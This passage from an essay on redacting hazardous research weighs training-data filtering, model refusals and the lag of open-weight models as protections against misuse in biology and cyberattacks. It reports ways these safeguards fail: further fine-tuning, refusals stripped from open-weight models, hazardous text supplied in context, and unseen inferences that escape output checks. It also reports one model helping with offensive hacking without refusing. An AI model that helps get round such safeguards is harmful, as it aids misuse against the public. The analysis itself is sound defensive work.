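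On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, though they kept some knowledge or skill at guessing. Tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology showed no apparent loss. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

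Filtering was also hard to undo. Anyone with an open-weight model can train it further, and protections added after the original training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. A likely reason is that the further training had to teach them the subject instead of just restoring access to knowledge they already had.

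Filtering worked much less well when the researchers supplied the information. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, choosing ones that non-experts would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well once they had the abstract. A separate technique, which disrupts a finished model's handling of the subject, made the supplied text less useful. But none of the protections held when the model was both trained further and given the text.

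O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little if its user could have found and read the same passage without it. That is convincing for questions that an abstract answers directly, but less so for a long protocol, which a novice may be able to find but need a model's help to follow.

The team also tried adding false information about the hazardous subjects to the training data. This did not work better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The models may have learned enough about the subject from these documents to guess better. This suggests that surrounding a hazardous method with false versions may not protect it.

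The models in these experiments were small and could not handle images. The team trained them only until the unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard biology questions, so nobody knows how well the same filter would work on a leading model. The team released its models but withheld the documents it had filtered out. A collection of everything a filter flags as hazardous would be convenient for someone planning misuse, even if each document in it is public.

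### Facts that other documents imply

A filter can remove every document that states a fact and still leave documents that imply it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave an early demonstration of how a model can use such clues. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance between a place identified only as "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away.

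A single distance from a known city reveals little, because it fits every point on a circle around that city. A second distance narrows the possibilities to the two points where the circles cross, and a third usually identifies the location. After training on such distances, the model could say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country and food, although no training statement contained that information. It did this without writing out any reasoning, so someone checking its output would not have seen the inference.

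Models also worked out a coin's bias from individual tosses and identified simple mathematical functions from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which failed to learn some of the functions at all. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models learning complicated patterns.

This is weaker evidence about redacted methods than it may seem. The model already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to match an unfamiliar label to it. It also had about 5,000 clues of the same kind for each hidden city. A method known to one laboratory may leave far fewer clues in print, and a model may have no familiar answer to match them to.

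Later work has found the same ability in other settings. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned only to choose risky options and could then describe themselves as risky. In an example from *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act as if it lived in that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models absorb more from sources that other training data show to be reliable, which would help them draw conclusions from a literature full of errors.

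These experiments concern habits and simple facts. None removed a scientific method from a model's training data to see whether the model could work it out. The results from O'Brien and colleagues are some evidence that a model could not. Their filtered models still trained on more than 90% of the original documents but scored no better than chance on the harder questions. A much larger model might infer more from the same documents. Researchers could test this safely by filtering everything about an obscure type of glue from the training data of models of several sizes.

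### Two filtered models in use

EvolutionaryScale left millions of viral sequences out of the training data for ESM3, its protein model, and filtered out keywords related to pathogens. Nick Sofroniew told the National Academies workshop that the model remained largely as useful but became worse at some tasks, such as predicting viral fitness. Many researchers use such models to study viruses or develop vaccines, and he said the limits reduce "the scientific value of the tool for those people". The company called its approach cautious and has left open whether future models will include the sequences.

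Redacting a paper withholds one method from its readers, but a filter like this makes the model less useful for a whole field, especially for scientists working on countermeasures. Anthony Gitter observed at the same workshop that some older tools that don't use AI perform comparably on certain tasks of this kind. Where they do, the filter hinders scientists less but also provides less protection. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that researchers at Princeton and partner organisations found limits to filtering in biological models but still consider it a useful first step.

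The Chinese company Moonshot filtered material related to cyberattacks out of the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the filtering and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

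The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so the released model was still far better at hacking than anything Moonshot had offered before. A rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could recover some of the capability Moonshot had removed by using that model instead.

Filtering probably did less here than in the biology experiments partly because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. A developer can remove descriptions of attacks, but a model that writes and repairs software well has already learned much of what an attacker needs. Kimi K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise facts found in a small share of documents. They also cite other studies in which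 filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer.

The effect of filtering training data may also depend on when it starts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more computing for the later stages of training. Leaving hacking material out of those stages would not erase what K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the beginning.

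### Who has to accept a refusal

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of requests that it should decline. A company that runs the model on its own computers can also screen questions and answers, look for suspicious patterns across conversations, and close accounts. These measures affect everyone who uses the model through the company, including people who would never think to look for a way around them.

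On a supervised model, screening can greatly reduce the number of successful attempts to get a forbidden answer, but O'Brien and colleagues doubt that it will stop all of them. Redaction may also make some questions harder to recognise as dangerous. A reader who has most of a method only needs to ask about the missing step, and that question may look like ordinary laboratory work. A filter strict enough to block it would also block many students and scientists.

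Refusals protect much less in an open-weight model, because users can remove them and the developer cannot see what anyone asks. Some models have few refusals to remove. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 helped with offensive hacking without refusing when British and American government institutes tested it. Developers of biological models often don't check what their models could contribute to misuse. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black cite an Epoch AI finding that fewer than 2.5% of model releases involved biosecurity tests beforehand.

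Filtering is therefore the more useful protection for an open-weight model, since it still works when the developer has no control over the user. A supervised model can have both protections. To reduce the harm to honest users, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train its model without the hazardous knowledge and connect it to a restricted database only for people it trusts. A vaccine researcher would get full answers, while a stranger would use a model that had never learned the material. This extends controlled access from the paper to the model and would need the same careful checks on applicants.

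### The lag and the decision to publish

Refusals protect only until an open-weight model can do the same work. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by comparing their scores on a broad index of AI progress. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier.

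The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Other major open-weight models were 71 to 175 days behind when they came out. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. None of these figures measures how well models restore missing steps in a paper, and the lag for that ability could be longer or shorter.

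Suppose that in January a leading supervised model becomes able to restore a step that a journal has cut, but refuses to do so. If open-weight models lag by three to seven months, one could restore the step by some time between April and August. The paper will still be in print, and the open-weight model's developer cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. Over ten years, the refusal would have protected the step for 2.5% to 6% of the time.

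Relying on model refusals to prevent misuse of a paper is therefore much like delaying publication. Both give defenders time, so an editor should ask what defenders will do with it.

The lag also gives editors some warning. Tests on open-weight models show what a misuser could restore now, while tests on the best closed models suggest what one could restore a few months later. The editor would need the developer's help to test the closed models, because a model could refuse to supply a step it is able to work out. If a closed model restores the missing step, the editor should assume that the redaction will soon lose most of its value. That could happen before publication, since Fouchier's paper came out six months after the US government asked for cuts in December 2011.

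If no closed model can restore the redacted step, the redaction should last at least as long as the unknown time before one succeeds, plus the lag before open-weight models catch up. That is a reason to publish the redacted version and keep testing, but not to release the full text. An editor can add the missing details later, but cannot withdraw them once an open-weight model has learned to use them. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found this danger in software, where an open-weight model could exploit published security fixes before users received them.

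### Could journals leave the problem to AI companies?

If AI companies could reliably keep their models from helping with misuse, journals might be able to publish everything. The few companies that run the most capable models should find it easier to agree on rules than the thousands of journals and websites that publish research. Companies can also strengthen refusals after a new danger becomes clear, and refusals can cover papers that have been in print for decades, which editors can no longer redact.

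Safeguards on a model do nothing about a skilled person who reads the full paper without using a model. Redaction can stop that person, but it does little against a model that can work out the missing step. The two measures also depend on each other. Filtering a method out of a model's training data loses much of its value if the user can paste in the full paper, and redacting the paper fails if the model recalls the details from another source.

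To illustrate how much the combination can matter, suppose that 100 people would try to misuse a paper. Forty use no model, 40 use a supervised model and 20 use an open-weight one. Both models can fill the gaps in a redacted paper when they answer. As in the earlier table of invented readers, everyone has a 10% chance of success with the full paper. With the redacted paper, the chance is 9% for people whose model fills the gaps and 2% for the rest.

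| Version of the paper | Successes if the supervised model answers | Successes if the supervised model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 10 |
| Redacted | 6.2 | 3.4 |

Refusals prevent no successes when the full paper is available, because these misusers can follow it without a model. Redaction alone prevents 3.8 successes, and redaction with refusals prevents 6.6, because the refusals keep 40 people from restoring what the editor removed.

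This advantage disappears if those 40 people switch to an equally capable open-weight model. All 60 people who use models can then fill the gaps, and the number of successes with the redacted paper returns to 6.2. The lag determines how long they would wait for such a model.

The argument for relying on AI companies is stronger when a model can coach a novice through a complete method. The novice in the earlier table had a 30% chance of success with the full paper and a model that explained it well. If the model refused and the novice's chance fell to 10%, the refusal would prevent most of the hazard without any redaction. A journal could then reasonably publish a method that defenders urgently need, as long as no capable open-weight model would soon offer the same coaching.

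Righetti and colleagues conclude that neither filters nor refusals are enough for biological models, because AI agents that write code are making such models easier to build and modify. They want developers to check their users. They also want governments to require screening of DNA orders and to secure hazardous new datasets, for instance with the biosecurity data levels described earlier. They estimate that training AlphaFold 2, a model of protein structure, cost about $1 million in 2021 and could cost as little as $50,000 now. Its public training data cost about $12 billion to produce.

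If data are much harder to replace than models, restricting a new dataset may delay misuse for years, while restricting a model may delay it only until someone trains another. Righetti and colleagues are unsure how far this is true, since small amounts of data may be enough for some narrow tasks.
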